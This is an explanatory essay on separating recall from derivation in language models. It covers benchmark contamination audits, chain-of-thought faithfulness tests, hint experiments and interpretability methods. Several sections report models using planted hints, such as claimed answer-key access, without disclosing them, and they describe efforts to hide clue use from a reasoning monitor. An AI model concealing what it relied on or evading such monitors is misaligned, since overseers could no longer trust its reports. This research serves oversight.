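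The size of the lead is better evidence. In the simulation, the lead falls by more than half at a threshold of 0.7, whereas Anthropic's lead on SWE-bench Pro fell by at most a seventh. For memorization to explain the rest of that lead, the auditor must have missed at least 130 memorized problems, but it flagged at most about 110. On SWE-bench Verified, it would need to have missed only about 41, and it flagged 40 to 75. An imperfect auditor could easily miss that many, and Anthropic gives no error rates for this one. Anthropic's argument is therefore fairly strong for Pro but much weaker for Verified.

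Removing flagged problems can also bias the comparison. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, both models solve 80, only the newer model solves another 10, and neither solves the rest, so the newer model leads by 10 points. If the filter removes five problems that only the newer model solved, the lead drops to 5.3 points, even if the newer model derived all five solutions. If it removes five that both models solved, the lead rises to 10.5 points.

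Anthropic calls its filter conservative because it also removes problems that the older models may have memorized. But the newer model probably solved most of those too, and removing problems that both solved slightly increases the newer model's lead. The filter reduces that lead only when it removes problems that the older models failed. It seems to have removed many of these, since the older models' scores rose under stricter filtering.

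OpenAI's audit gives another reason to doubt SWE-bench Verified. A score of 93.9% leaves about 30 failures, so Mythos Preview must have passed at least 51 of the 82 problems with flawed tests, which OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible. The model may have remembered what the tests expected or guessed names from each project's conventions. The audit's engineers may also have judged some of the tests too harshly.

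*How good is Mythos?*, an outside analysis, also mentions possible memorization on Pro as a concern. It puts the model about three months ahead of the trend on that set, compared with a month or two on many others. Anthropic also reports gains on private coding tests that are in no training data. Like gains on remade questions, these would be the best evidence against memorization, but outsiders can't check them.

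### Code reproduced without its license

A programmer who accepts a model's output without knowing its source can also accidentally violate the license of the code it reproduces. Open-source licenses usually let anyone reuse code on certain conditions, such as keeping the author's copyright notice. *Copyleft* licenses also require software that incorporates the code to be released on the same terms.

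In *LiCoEval* (2024), Xu, Gao and colleagues measured how often language models might be copying open-source code. They first looked for a degree of similarity that would rule out independent creation, then tested 14 models. Even the best-performing models generated code that was this similar to existing open-source code 0.88% to 2.01% of the time. Most of the models failed to give accurate license information for it, especially for code under copyleft licenses.

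The models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. A model may fail to name a license because ordinary training keeps no record of sources. The programmer still doesn't learn the license, so searching for the code's more unusual lines is safer than asking the model.

### Knowing a solution without using it

Even a perfect completion test can't show where a particular answer came from. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 361 of the 500 questions in MATH-500 when given the full text, and it could complete 273 from their first 60%, so at least 134 questions are in both groups. The model knew their wording, but a model that is good at high school mathematics could solve many of them, so it may have derived the answers.

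Similarly, a mathematician who can recite Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes can also work it out again, and a reader couldn't tell from a written copy whether the mathematician had recalled the proof or derived it.

A tester can learn more by comparing the published solution, the model's recitation of it, and the disputed answer. Shared details that the proof doesn't require are strong evidence of recall if the task records rule out copying. If the model can recite the published proof but submitted a different argument, it didn't recall that proof, though it may have recalled another. The comparison adds little when the proof is short and standard.

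Patches can be even harder to classify. In the case where Mythos Preview built and tested its own repair and then seemed to recall the official one, an auditor that saw only the final patch would have flagged it as memorized. That label would have been correct for the submitted code, but the model had already solved the problem with its own repair.

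## Changing the stated reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it

A model may recite a solution that it didn't use to reach its answer. A tester can check this by changing the model's stated reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes too. If the model still answers 400 to the worksheet problem when the steps are missing or wrong, something other than those steps probably produced the number.

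Most of these tests go back to 2023, when Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, replaced it with rows of dots, and reworded it. A later variation hides the answer but keeps the steps.

### Four changes to the worksheet solution

Suppose a model wrote out the argument about last digits and answered 400. A tester could change that argument in four ways:

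| Change | Example | If the model recalled 400 | If it derived 400 from the written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | Stop after the first sentence | It still answers 400 | It answers 400 less often |
| Insert an error | Add 5 to the list of allowed last digits | It still answers 400 | It answers 500 |
| Replace the steps with filler | Put dots where the argument was | It answers 400, however few the dots | It answers 400 less often |
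| Hide the answer but keep the steps | Delete "400" wherever it occurs | It answers 400, and would do so without the steps | It completes the calculation and answers 400 |

Hiding the answer detects copying, because a model that had read "400" in the text will do worse once the number is gone. It can't separate recall from derivation, since a model doing either should still answer 400.

The predictions for recall assume that the model remembered the number itself. If it recited a whole solution line by line, cutting the solution short could stop it from reaching the answer, and the test would wrongly point to derivation. Inserting an error can mislead in a similar way, because a model that recalled both 400 and the last-digit argument may still follow the altered argument to 500. This shows only that the model can calculate from the steps it is given.

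To run these tests, the tester writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. This is easy with an open model, but some commercial services don't allow it, and some show only a summary of the reasoning.

### How much the answers depended on the steps

Lanham's team tested a model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The written reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, while reasoning raised its AQuA score from 28% to 43%.

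The researchers had another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, then let the first model continue from there. In one example, the model's answer depended on the altered step. The question asked what share of a population owned at least four televisions, if 30% owned at least one and 24% of those owned at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

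On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the smaller model's answer (13 billion weights) more often than the larger model's (175 billion). A stronger model can do more without writing anything down, so an answer that doesn't depend on the written steps is weaker evidence of recall when the model is strong or the question is easy.

The position of the change also affects the result, because models often keep writing after reaching an answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) asked five models for a trial answer after each step, and found that 41% to 52% of their reasoning came after the first trial answer that matched the final one. An error inserted in that last part will rarely change the final answer, whether the model derived it or recalled it.

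*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured how the effect of errors depends on where they are inserted in the reasoning. The researchers altered 20% of the numbers in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, either before or after the point where the model settled on its answer. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the errors came before that point and in 95% when they came after it. A tester should therefore find that point first, by cutting off the reasoning after each sentence and asking for an answer, and then insert errors before it.

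### When the answer survives without any steps

Sometimes a model gives the right answer without writing any steps. It may have recalled the answer or calculated it silently.

The difficulty of a problem helps distinguish recall from derivation. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* tested three models built from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. Without written reasoning, they solved around 20% of grade-school problems in English, French and Chinese. On AIME problems, correct answers rarely appeared before the models had written most of their reasoning. A correct answer without written steps would thus be stronger evidence of recall on an AIME problem than on a grade-school problem, at least for models of that strength. The researchers also found some memorization, but it didn't explain all of the early answers.

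Adding filler, such as a row of dots, before the answer can reveal silent calculation. The extra processing can help a model that is still calculating, but it should make little difference to one that only has to look up a number. Lanham's team found no benefit from dots in 2023, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that they raised accuracy in several open models. In some of its tasks, the model had to retrieve a fact and add a two-digit number to it in one unwritten step. The filler helped only if it came between the question and the answer.

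However, if a model fails after its steps are replaced with filler, the filler itself may have caused the failure. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that the effect of filler depends on the task and the kind of filler, and that it never helps as much as written reasoning. On a multiplication task, filling the space with Fibonacci numbers raised one model's accuracy by 1.5%, while lists of animals, fruits or colors lowered it to nearly zero.

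Altered problems provide a better control. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) made models give immediate answers to a test's original questions and to reworded versions with different numbers. A model that calculates silently should do about equally well on both, while one that memorized the answers should do worse on the reworded versions. In the worksheet problem, the tester would ask for an immediate answer for 1 to 1,000 and then for 1 to 1,370. If the model always answers 400 to the first but never 548 to the second, it has very probably memorized the 400.

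Removing the reasoning helps reveal any advantage from memory, which is hidden when a capable model solves the altered versions by writing out the steps. Lan and colleagues found that the performance gap between contaminated and clean questions widened as they cut more of the reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reach the right answer despite errors in their reasoning, and repeats its experiment on problems with new names and numbers as a similar control.

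This method can also detect memorization that a completion test misses. A model trained on a reworded copy of a question may have memorized the answer but not the original wording. Lan and colleagues gave contaminated versions of Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each grade-school question, with 16 attempts per question. A version contaminated with the original questions reached the correct answer for 39.8% of them, while one contaminated with paraphrases did so for only 17.6%.

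The score is for a whole test rather than a single answer. If the model gives the same answer after its reasoning is deleted, that shows only that it could have answered without the reasoning, and it may still have used it originally.

### Hint experiments and the disclosure rate

With recall, the tester usually doesn't know whether the model had a stored answer to use. Researchers avoid this problem by putting an answer in the prompt themselves. These *hint experiments* are the closest controlled model of a copied answer, and they have three steps:

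1. Ask a multiple-choice question and note the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)".
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, check whether its reasoning says that it used the hint.

The disclosure rate is the number of switches in which the model discloses the hint, divided by the number of switches the hint caused. A model sometimes changes its answer without any hint, so the researchers subtract the switches expected by chance:

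disclosure rate = disclosures ÷ (switches to the hinted option − switches expected by chance)

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. When hints are added, it switches to the hinted option 200 times and to each of the other two options 30 times. About 30 of the 200 switches to the hinted option are probably due to chance, which leaves 170. If the model discloses the hint in 68 cases, the disclosure rate is 68/170, or 40%. Without the correction for chance, it would be 68/200, or 34%.

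The correction assumes that chance switches fall evenly across the options, which often isn't true. In one test without hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52 of 198 graduate-level science questions wrong. On a second attempt, also without hints, it got 16 of those 52 right. If the second prompts had contained hints to the right answers, the hints would have appeared to cause those 16 switches.

### Anthropic's 2025 study and two replications

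Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured the disclosure rates given earlier, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, in a 2025 study that used six kinds of hint. The models wrote longer reasoning when they left out the hint than when they disclosed it, so a long explanation doesn't show that a model has disclosed what it used.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions. All the hints pointed to wrong answers, and they changed the models' answers 10,276 times. Young did not correct for chance. The models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The kind of hint made a large difference:

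| What the hint claimed | Disclosed |
|---|---|
| The answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |

Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. A rougher count based on keywords found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93% of the traces and none of the final answers.

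These rates give a rough idea of how much a reader can infer when a model doesn't mention a source. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that the model copied its answer, and assumes that a model that hadn't copied would never mention a source. If the full reasoning doesn't mention one, the probability of copying falls to about 11%. If the reader sees only the final answer and it doesn't mention one, the probability falls to about 42%.

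Another replication in 2026 tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic had reported that its newer models rarely used such hints, which made the test uninformative. The replication found that every Claude model still followed them, though the newer ones did so less often than the models in the 2025 study. They followed correct hints much more often than incorrect ones.

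All thirty models were more likely to disclose an incorrect hint than a correct one, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference came from the experiment's design, because a correct hint can cause a switch only on a question the model first got wrong, and the model might have solved that question without the hint on a second try. When the researchers removed every question that a model ever solved without help in five attempts, the difference fell to 19 points but remained in all thirty models. Few questions were usable for measuring correct hints, with as few as 11 per model on one of the tests.

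Correct hints are better than wrong ones for judging where an answer came from, since most recalled and copied answers are right. Young cites an even starker result from a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, where the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Disclosure rates measured with wrong hints, including Young's, therefore probably overstate how often models disclose ordinary copying.

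Neither replication reproduced Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. Young found that it disclosed 74.8% of hints, compared with 39% in the original study, and suggests that more explicit hints, a different version of the model, or a more lenient judge may explain the difference. The thirty-model study also found a much higher disclosure rate than Anthropic's. In that study, R1 followed incorrect hints far less often than Anthropic had reported, and the researchers couldn't explain why. When they used an older model, Claude 3 Opus, to judge disclosure, the rate came close to Anthropic's. Young's two methods of judging gave rates of 69.7% and 82.6% for the same responses. Anthropic's 39% may therefore depend as much on the judge as on the model.

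A model that leaves out a hint once may mention it on another attempt. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) had three small models answer repeatedly and checked whether any of their explanations mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, one model's rate of mentioning it at least once rose to nearly 90% by 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. The researchers argue that many explanations that omit the hint are incomplete rather than false. This is a reason to run the model many times on a disputed answer and search all the reasoning for a mention of a source.

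### Harder questions and harder clues

Written reasoning may be much more informative when a model can't do the task without it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* makes this argument ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reran Anthropic's tests with several changes:

- It replaced multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, which are nearly impossible to guess. It used only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.
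- It wrote 131 clues. Some stated the answer outright, while others required work. One was a programmer's note that gave the answer as the length of a Latin sentence plus 4,002, which comes to 4,056.
- It measured how often each model could solve each clue with no written reasoning.
- It told the models that the mathematics problem was unsolvable and that the clue was the problem to solve. Without such prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time.

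METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B, looking for runs in which the model neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. It found only three plausible cases among 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, and in those three the model may have solved the original problem instead.

This standard is looser than Anthropic's. If the clue's steps were to multiply 8 by 2 and add 7, it would accept a model that claimed to have dreamed of those steps. That reasoning shows how the model calculated the answer but gives a false account of where the calculation came from. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, the model did not do so reliably, even for complex clues.

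METR also gave the reasoning, without the clue, to OpenAI's o3 and asked whether the model that wrote it had used a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that didn't. It caught about 99% even when the clue stated the answer outright, although models often failed to disclose those clues. Specialists spent 119 hours trying to write prompts that would hide the use of a clue, but they couldn't get past the detector without making the reasoning look odd.

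METR acknowledges that the experiment was artificial. Many of the clues resembled one another, and the unusual prompts may have made them easier to detect. The experiment is still good evidence that models of that generation rarely hid a calculation they needed to write down. The low disclosure rates in earlier studies came from hints that a model could use without writing anything.

### Why recall resembles an easy clue

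A model may need only one step to recall an answer, however hard the problem is. Deriving the answer to a difficult counting problem might take pages, but if the number is stored in the weights, the model can output it as easily as the name of a capital city. Recall is therefore more like a clue that states the answer outright, so METR's three cases in 21,272 can't be used to estimate how often models would disclose recall.

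The detector's success on easy clues is more relevant, but it depended on the problems being too hard for the models. Their reasoning couldn't contain a sound derivation of the answer, and METR had told the detector to look for answers that appeared without explanation. A model that recalls only the final number for a problem it can't solve leaves the same kind of gap in its reasoning, which a careful reader could also find.

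There may be no such gap if the model can solve the problem or has memorized the whole solution. METR told its detector not to treat advanced theorems or well-known results as suspicious if they were related to the problem, so the detector probably wouldn't flag a proof recited from a journal.

### Final answers or solution templates

Researchers have also asked whether models depend more on a remembered answer or on a remembered pattern of solution. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* examined this in 2025 with 158 Chinese questions, each a slightly altered version of a familiar puzzle. The researchers put different amounts of the solution in the prompt and measured accuracy. The averages below are calculated from the results of the five models that they tested under every condition:

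| What the prompt contained besides the question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 89.5% |
| A solution that included the answer | 77.0% |
| The same solution with the answer masked | 57.8% |
| The solution without any sentence that revealed the answer | 46.5% |
| Nothing | 28.6% |

Masking the answer while keeping the rest of the solution lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points. But the models still scored 29 points higher with the masked solution than with the question alone, so they used the steps as well.

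The researchers then made the answer and the steps conflict, taking the wrong answer or steps from the familiar version of the puzzle. The models were right 56.6% of the time with the correct answer and wrong steps, 41.4% with the wrong answer and correct steps, and 8.1% when both were wrong. The researchers conclude that models' memory is tied mainly to final answers rather than patterns of reasoning.

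The results are better evidence about copying than about memory. The answers and steps were in the prompt, and the researchers had chosen questions that were unlikely to be in the training data. The experiment therefore shows that models given both rely more on the answer than on the steps, which may not hold when the answer and steps are stored in the weights. Models had written the solutions after seeing the answers, so some solutions may have been poor justifications that didn't lead to the answer. That would make the steps look less useful than they are in a real derivation.

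Across the ten models in the study, supplying the answer raised accuracy by 56.6 percentage points, but the models cited it in only 19.8% of their responses. Even if every citation came from a case where the supplied answer made the difference, the models disclosed it in at most about 35% of such cases.

A supplied answer can also influence a model that rejects it. In another trial, the researchers gave the models the correct answer but told them it was incorrect. OpenAI's o3 then got 7.2% right, compared with 25.9% when it saw only the question, apparently because it avoided the supplied answer. The usual hint experiment would miss this effect because it counts only switches towards the hint.

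## Tracing an answer to training data and internal computation

Researchers with access to a model's training data can search it for the source of an answer, which tests on the model's written steps can't identify. Those with access to the weights can trace part of the computation that led to the answer. Usually only the developer has both the data and the weights, so researchers have tried most of these methods on small or mid-sized open models.

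### How reworded questions pass the filters

Developers search their training data mainly to keep test questions out of it. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used three filters:

- The exact filter removed any document that contained at least five question-and-answer pairs from a test, word for word. It works best on multiple-choice tests.
- The approximate filter, meant for longer questions, listed every sequence of 20 consecutive tokens in the tests and in the training data. It removed documents with an overlap of more than 40%.
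- The marker filter removed documents containing a *canary string*, a distinctive run of characters that some test makers put in their files so that developers can find and exclude them.

Staff then searched the remaining data by hand for fragments of questions and answers. They found little contamination for many tests, including Humanity's Last Exam. But the filters had missed the AIME material that may explain the unsupported answer of 237.

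Filters that look for five question-and-answer pairs or a canary string can miss a forum page about one competition problem. The page doesn't contain that many pairs, and the person who posts a solution has no reason to add a canary string. The approximate filter should do better, but it can miss a page if a few words are changed.

Suppose a question is 60 tokens long, so it contains 41 sequences of 20 tokens. If a website changes only the 30th token, 20 of the sequences change and 21 still match. The overlap is 51%, and the filter removes the page. If the website changes the 20th and 40th tokens, only the last sequence still matches. The overlap falls to 2% and the page stays in the training data, although 58 of the 60 tokens are the same.

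This calculation assumes that the overlap is a share of the question's sequences, but Anthropic doesn't specify this. If it is a share of the document's sequences, a long page can pass even if it contains an exact copy of the question. A 2,000-token page has 1,981 sequences, and the question's 41 are 2% of them.

A lower threshold would catch more copies but also remove pages that merely share standard phrases. A developer's statement that it filtered out a test is therefore only modest evidence that the model didn't recall the answers, especially if the questions have circulated in many versions. Anthropic suggests that both test makers and people who publish models' answers add canary strings to what they release.

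Outsiders can't repeat these searches on a commercial model, so they depend on what the developer discloses, and some developers disclose more than others. According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, Anthropic's document gives more information about contamination than the OpenAI and Google documents Simula compared it with.

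### Matching an answer against open training data

When a model's training data is public, anyone can search it for the text of a particular answer. *OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models. It finds the longest stretches of a response that also occur word for word in the training data, keeps those made up of the rarest tokens, and displays the documents that contain them. The institute indexed the data in advance, so a search through trillions of tokens takes seconds.

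A match is stronger evidence of recall when the matching text is longer and more specific to the question. In the worksheet problem, the phrase "divisible by neither 2 nor 5" could come from thousands of pages. A match to a whole sentence of the last-digit argument, on a page that asks the same question, would be much better evidence. The tool's developers warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model to write the text. The search also misses paraphrases.

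### Influence functions

To find out whether a document affected an answer, a developer could retrain the model without it and see whether the answer became less probable. Doing this for every document would take far too much computation. *Influence functions* instead estimate the change in probability from the finished model.

The method treats training as a search for the weights that best predict all the documents together. Giving one document slightly more importance would move the weights a little, and this would change the probability of the answer. The basic formula is:

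influence = g(answer) × H⁻¹ × g(document)

Here g(answer) describes how the answer's log-probability changes as each weight changes, and g(document) does the same for the document. H describes how sharply the model's overall error rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for how much the rest of the training data limits the document's effect on the weights.

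In an imaginary model with a single weight, all three are ordinary numbers. If g(document) is 0.5, H is 4 and g(answer) is 2, then raising the document's importance by a small amount *e* moves the weight by 0.5/4 × *e*, or 0.125*e*. The log-probability of the answer then rises by 2 × 0.125*e*, or 0.25*e*, so the influence is 0.25. A negative influence would mean the document made the answer less likely. In a real model H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

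In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025) used this method to rank 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Some questions asked for facts, and others were simple mathematics problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

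For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematics problems, the figures were about 7% and zero. The documents that influenced the mathematics answers more often demonstrated a method, for instance with a formula or code for calculating slopes. A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence others with different numbers.

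Derivation should leave this kind of trace, because a method applies to new problems as well as old ones. But the ranked documents were a small part of the training data, so the answer could have been in a document that wasn't ranked. The problems were also simple, with interchangeable numbers, and a famous competition problem might give a very different result. For a disputed proof, the distinction is less clear, because a paper that demonstrates the method may also contain the whole proof.

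### Scoring an answer one token at a time

*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces STIM, which scores each token separately. A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which parts the model recalled.

At each point in the solution, STIM takes the 20 tokens that the model rated most probable. It counts how often each of them occurs with a certain context in the training data, then compares the two rankings. It does this for three contexts:

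| Score | Context used for the counts |
|---|---|
| Local | The longest run of text just before the token that also precedes it somewhere in the training data |
| Mid-range | The five most influential tokens in the shortest stretch of the model's own answer that is enough to make it write the token |
| Long-range | The five most influential tokens in the question |

The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, it is:

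score = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose there were only four candidates, and the rankings agreed except that the second and third were swapped. The squared differences would add up to 2, and the score would be 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" occurred in a list, and it wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The number 5 had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. The model probably continued a common phrase, "appearing 5", instead of counting.

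Li and colleagues tested whether high scores could locate errors in OLMo 2 13B's solutions. Another model found the first faulty step in each wrong solution, and GPT-4o marked which tokens in that step were wrong. The token with the highest score was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token picked at random. The method did best on grade-school problems (46% against 16%) and worst on capitalizing book titles (17% against 10%).

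These rates apply only to steps already identified as faulty. On ordinary problems, correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones, presumably because familiar patterns usually lead to the right result. The relationship reversed when the researchers made the problems unusual, for example by writing numbers in base 2. Readers therefore can't use a high score to judge whether a step is right.

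The local score was the highest of the three for 44% to 67% of the wrong tokens, depending on the task. If the three were equally important, each would be highest for about a third of the wrong tokens.

STIM is also poorly suited to detecting a recited proof, because it measures how closely the model follows frequent patterns rather than whether it recalls a particular solution. If the model reproduces a rare proof word for word, the matching run before each token is a long piece of that proof, and only one token follows it in the training data. The other 19 candidates are tied at zero. With the usual treatment of ties, this limits the local score to about 0.38, even if the model ranks the right token first. A common phrase with many possible endings can score twice as high.

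Writing out steps made OLMo 2 less accurate at capitalizing book titles. It capitalized them correctly 87.5% of the time when it answered immediately, but only 26.7% when it reasoned first. It had probably memorized many of the titles whole and made mistakes when it worked through them word by word.

### Circuit tracing

The weights offer a different kind of evidence, because a model that recalls an answer should reach it by a different internal route from one that calculates it. *Circuit tracing* tries to map that route for a single prompt. Anthropic researchers set out the method in 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. It has four steps:

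1. Train a substitute for parts of the model that produces similar results from *features*, which are patterns of activity that people can often label, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 6".
2. Run the prompt and estimate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the output.
3. Remove the weak connections, and group and label the remaining features.
4. Change a feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as the map predicts.

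The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The map had a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and when they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This showed that the model had used the intermediate step, although it hadn't written it down. But the map also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the answer drew on both a calculation and a stored association.

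If a model recalled a solution, we would expect strong connections directly from the features that recognize the problem to the answer, and little contribution from features for intermediate results. Anthropic found signs of this when it traced the case in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out 24 and then answered 48. The traced connections still need interpretation, because a model can also recall facts while deriving an answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59.

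The researchers also reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and these prompts were short. The fourth step matters because the substitute can reach an output by a different route from the original. A proof of several pages involves thousands of tokens, each with its own map, and nobody has shown that circuit tracing can separate recall from derivation at that length.

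### A direction for reasoning and memory

A simpler approach is to look for one signal that distinguishes derivation from recall. As a model reads a question, each of its layers represents the text as a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in space, and a *direction* is a line along which such points can move.

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a line in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They collected questions that call for reasoning, such as grade-school mathematics, and questions that call for memory, such as facts about well-known people and places. They recorded the activations at the end of each question, just before the model began its answer, and subtracted one average from the other:

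direction = average for reasoning questions − average for memory questions

The direction separated the two groups across several subjects and in both English and Chinese. On a broad set of exam questions, a question's position along the direction also agreed closely with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question required (rank correlation 0.84 for Llama 3 8B).

The researchers then added a multiple of the direction to the activations while the models answered. A positive multiple raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the reasoning questions in that exam set from 29.2% to 44.7%, and a negative one raised its accuracy on the memory questions from 37.5% to 50.1%. Mistral 7B gained only 0.9 points on the reasoning questions. These experiments are better evidence than the separation alone because they show that moving along the direction affects performance.

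Another experiment comes closer to testing where an answer came from. Moving the models away from reasoning reduced their accuracy less on familiar grade-school problems than on versions with new numbers, and a small move slightly improved their accuracy on the familiar ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen the familiar problems in training and answered them from memory. That explanation is reasonable, but if the altered versions were harder, any disturbance could have reduced accuracy on them more.

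The direction cannot yet show whether a model recalled or derived a particular answer. The researchers sorted questions by what they seemed to require, and never had a set of answers known to be recalled or derived. Even when a model is about to recall 400 from the memorized worksheet, its activations may fall on the reasoning side because the question is about counting numbers.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found that the wording of the questions can account for most of the separation between mathematical and factual ones. The experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and 400 questions, half mathematical and half factual. A direction in the model sorted 99.75% of them correctly, but a program that used only which words each question contained sorted 96% correctly. In an earlier comparison of two sets, question length alone was enough to sort about 96.5% correctly, so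 Nabi matched the lengths in the main experiment.

The direction also changed with further training. Nabi compared the model with a public version that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics. Both versions separated the questions almost perfectly, but the average cosine between their directions was 0.45 (identical directions would have a cosine of 1). The study covers one small model, but commercial models go through a great deal of reinforcement learning, so their developers would at least have to measure the direction again for each version.

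### A pure memorizer can look like a rule learner

Before treating a signal as a sign of derivation, researchers need to check whether a system that can't derive anything would also produce it, as the comparison with a word counter illustrates. In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) ran this test on a claim about how language models learn verbs.

Jian and Manning followed GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, through its training and measured how its predictions of the words after a verb changed. Verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", became distinguishable from verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk", about 50 training steps before verbs in the same class began to diverge. Jian and Manning concluded that the model learns the general class first and the individual verbs later. A simple counting program showed the opposite order, which seemed to confirm that the order in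 GPT-2 reflected something about how the model learns.

Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated learners that could only memorize. Each learner kept a separate count for every verb and used nothing it had seen with one verb to predict another. It estimated the probability of a word after a verb as:

(times seen with the verb + *k*) / (all observations of the verb + *k* × vocabulary size)

The number *k* controls how strongly the learner reacts to each observation. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, every word starts at a probability of 0.001. After one observation, the observed word's probability rises to about 0.5 if *k* is 0.001, but only to about 0.002 if *k* is 1.

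Changing this setting was enough to reverse the order. When *k* was 0.1 or less, the differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98% of simulations. When *k* was 1, the classes appeared first in 70% and the individual verbs in 17%, with the rest tied or inconclusive. This is partly because the two events are measured differently. Classes count as distinct once verbs are consistently closer to their own class, however small the distances, but individual verbs count as distinct only when their average distance passes a fixed threshold, which a cautious learner takes longer to reach.

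The order of learning is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a rule. The simulations used invented verbs, and they don't show that GPT-2 only memorizes. They also cover only the words a learner predicts, so a memorizer's activations or circuits might still differ from those of a model that learned the rule. Nobody appears to have compared the two using the reasoning direction, so there is no good estimate of how often that direction would falsely indicate derivation.

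Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether the two kinds of knowledge can be separated in such systems. Learning how "give" behaves partly means learning what it shares with "sell". Similarly, a model that has memorized many worked solutions may have stored the method in the same weights as the answers.

### Models that could not have memorized the solutions

Researchers can create a known case by controlling everything the model reads. In *Physics of Language Models*, part 2.1, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. All arithmetic wrapped around at 23, so that 17 + 13 was 7, which kept the calculations easy and made the difficulty depend on the order of the steps.

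The researchers defined a solution's template as what is left after removing its names and numbers. The longest problems in the harder training set had at least 90 trillion possible templates, far too many for a model with about 100 million weights to store. The researchers also split the templates so that none appeared in both training and testing.

The models solved about 99% of new problems with as many steps as the longest in training. Those trained on problems of up to 21 steps also solved about 94% of problems with 28 steps and 83% to 85% of those with 32. Under these conditions, the models must have derived their answers. This evidence is much firmer than the evidence for any commercial model, because the researchers knew every document in the training data.

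Even these genuine derivations left out the models' planning. The models almost never wrote an unnecessary step, which requires some planning. Ye and colleagues looked for the plan with *probing*, which trains a simple program to read a particular fact from the activations. Before the models wrote anything, their activations already indicated which quantities the solution would need.

### Models with a known dose of memorization

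Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, did the reverse and deliberately made models memorize. They took 50 questions with their answers from each of five public tests, mixed them repeatedly into the training data, and kept another 950 from each test out of it. They then trained several versions of each model with different pressure to memorize, controlled by a number α between 0 and 1:

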